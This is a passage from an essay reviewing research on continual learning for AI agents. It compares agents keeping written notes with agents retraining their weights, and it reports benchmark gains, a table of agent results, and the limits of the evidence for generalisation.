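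This division of labour suits many jobs. The scaffolding firm's billing rule belongs in a note because it would be wrong for most other customers of the same model. The firm can also keep its notes when the model changes, whereas it would have to train a correction to the weights again for the next release. When developers have a lot of new data, Dohare and colleagues observe, they have usually discarded the old network and trained another on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

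*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that monthly retraining improves a model's general understanding of the world but not its grasp of the current state of a job, which exists only in the model's context. A new release may understand hire contracts better but not know that the yard manager retired yesterday, though a note can supply that fact. The solution is less clear for lessons that are both local and hard to write down, like the clerk's sense of which irregularities are worth a phone call. They are too specific to one firm for the developer's next training run, and Patel's example of the saxophone students suggests that notes may not capture them either.

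Writing a useful note is also harder than it sounds, because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself would not know. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested how well this works. One of their tasks has 40 questions about a database with misleading table names and prices in mixed units, and the score depends on how few trial queries the model needs. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

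gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Across six kinds of task, experience closed only 25.4% of the gap to a perfect score for the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The same model closed 18.2% of the gap with a notepad that it maintained itself. ACE closed 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, too, the model did better with the full record than with its own notes. The models often stuck to early beliefs after feedback had shown those beliefs to be wrong.

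### Agents that keep their experience

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested stronger models, again with fixed weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 jobs from 89 professional roles, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its notes and skills throughout. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the jobs, even with feedback and a second attempt. These figures depend on both the ability to learn and the ability to do the work, since an agent that cannot pass the first assignment never gets to use its experience on the rest.

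*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of experience by comparing two versions of each agent. One kept its conversation and files from task to task, and the other started afresh every time. The agents had half an hour per task to build a program that made predictions from data, such as forecasts of traffic or electricity use. The tasks came in series of three to five that shared some structure.

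| Agent | Gain in search score | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The search score averages the quality of the best solution so far over the whole half hour, so agents that find good solutions early score higher. Experience raised this score for all five agents. The agents with experience led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for this earlier start and for the quality of the first solution, no agent had any advantage left, so experience did not make the agents better at improving a solution once they had one.

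Qin and colleagues also tested the effect of written notes alone. Before each task in a series, a fresh agent received notes either on the earlier tasks in that series or from an unrelated series. With the relevant notes, three of the four agents produced better first solutions but were slower to find good solutions overall. Some notes were harmful because they were too specific. For example, Sonnet 4.6 kept using a weaker type of forecasting model because a note recommended it. The agents that played ARC-AGI-3 made a similar mistake when they carried a theory from one level to the next.

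These results are tentative because the series were short and most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. Strong agents may also have had little room to improve on simple forecasting tasks. Still, this is close to a direct test of Lampinen's cumulative learning. The agents mainly showed the easier half of it, a faster start, as a mathematician would have in a neighbouring field. Four of the five also reached a better final result than their fresh counterparts on more than half of the tasks, but only Sonnet 4.6 gained much on average.

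### Whether changing the weights would do better

The disappointing results for notes partly support premise 3, but they don't establish premise 4, because the failures may have a cause that changing the weights would not remove. Sonnet 4.6 had the right information about its earlier forecasts and applied it too broadly. If training had put the same lesson into its weights, it might have applied the lesson just as broadly, and nobody could have fixed the problem by deleting a line from its notes.

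Forgetting is no longer a strong reason to reject premise 4, because large pre-trained models can absorb new material without losing most of the old, especially if the training mixes in some earlier data or uses the model's own output. The evidence in favour of the premise is more limited. SDFT kept three subjects in one small model, and Hope kept two languages, but both results mainly show retention. The best sign of forward transfer is a 62% success rate on share prices, and chance may largely explain that result. So it is plausible that models can keep their skills, as premise 4 claims, but the premise's claim about generalisation is unproven.

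A fair test would give two copies of the same strong model a year of work at a firm like the scaffolding company. Both would keep searchable notes, but one would also train on its own experience every night. Then both would take over the payroll, which neither had done before. If the copy that had trained every night needed fewer corrections to learn the job, that would be a kind of evidence for premise 4 that none of these studies provides.
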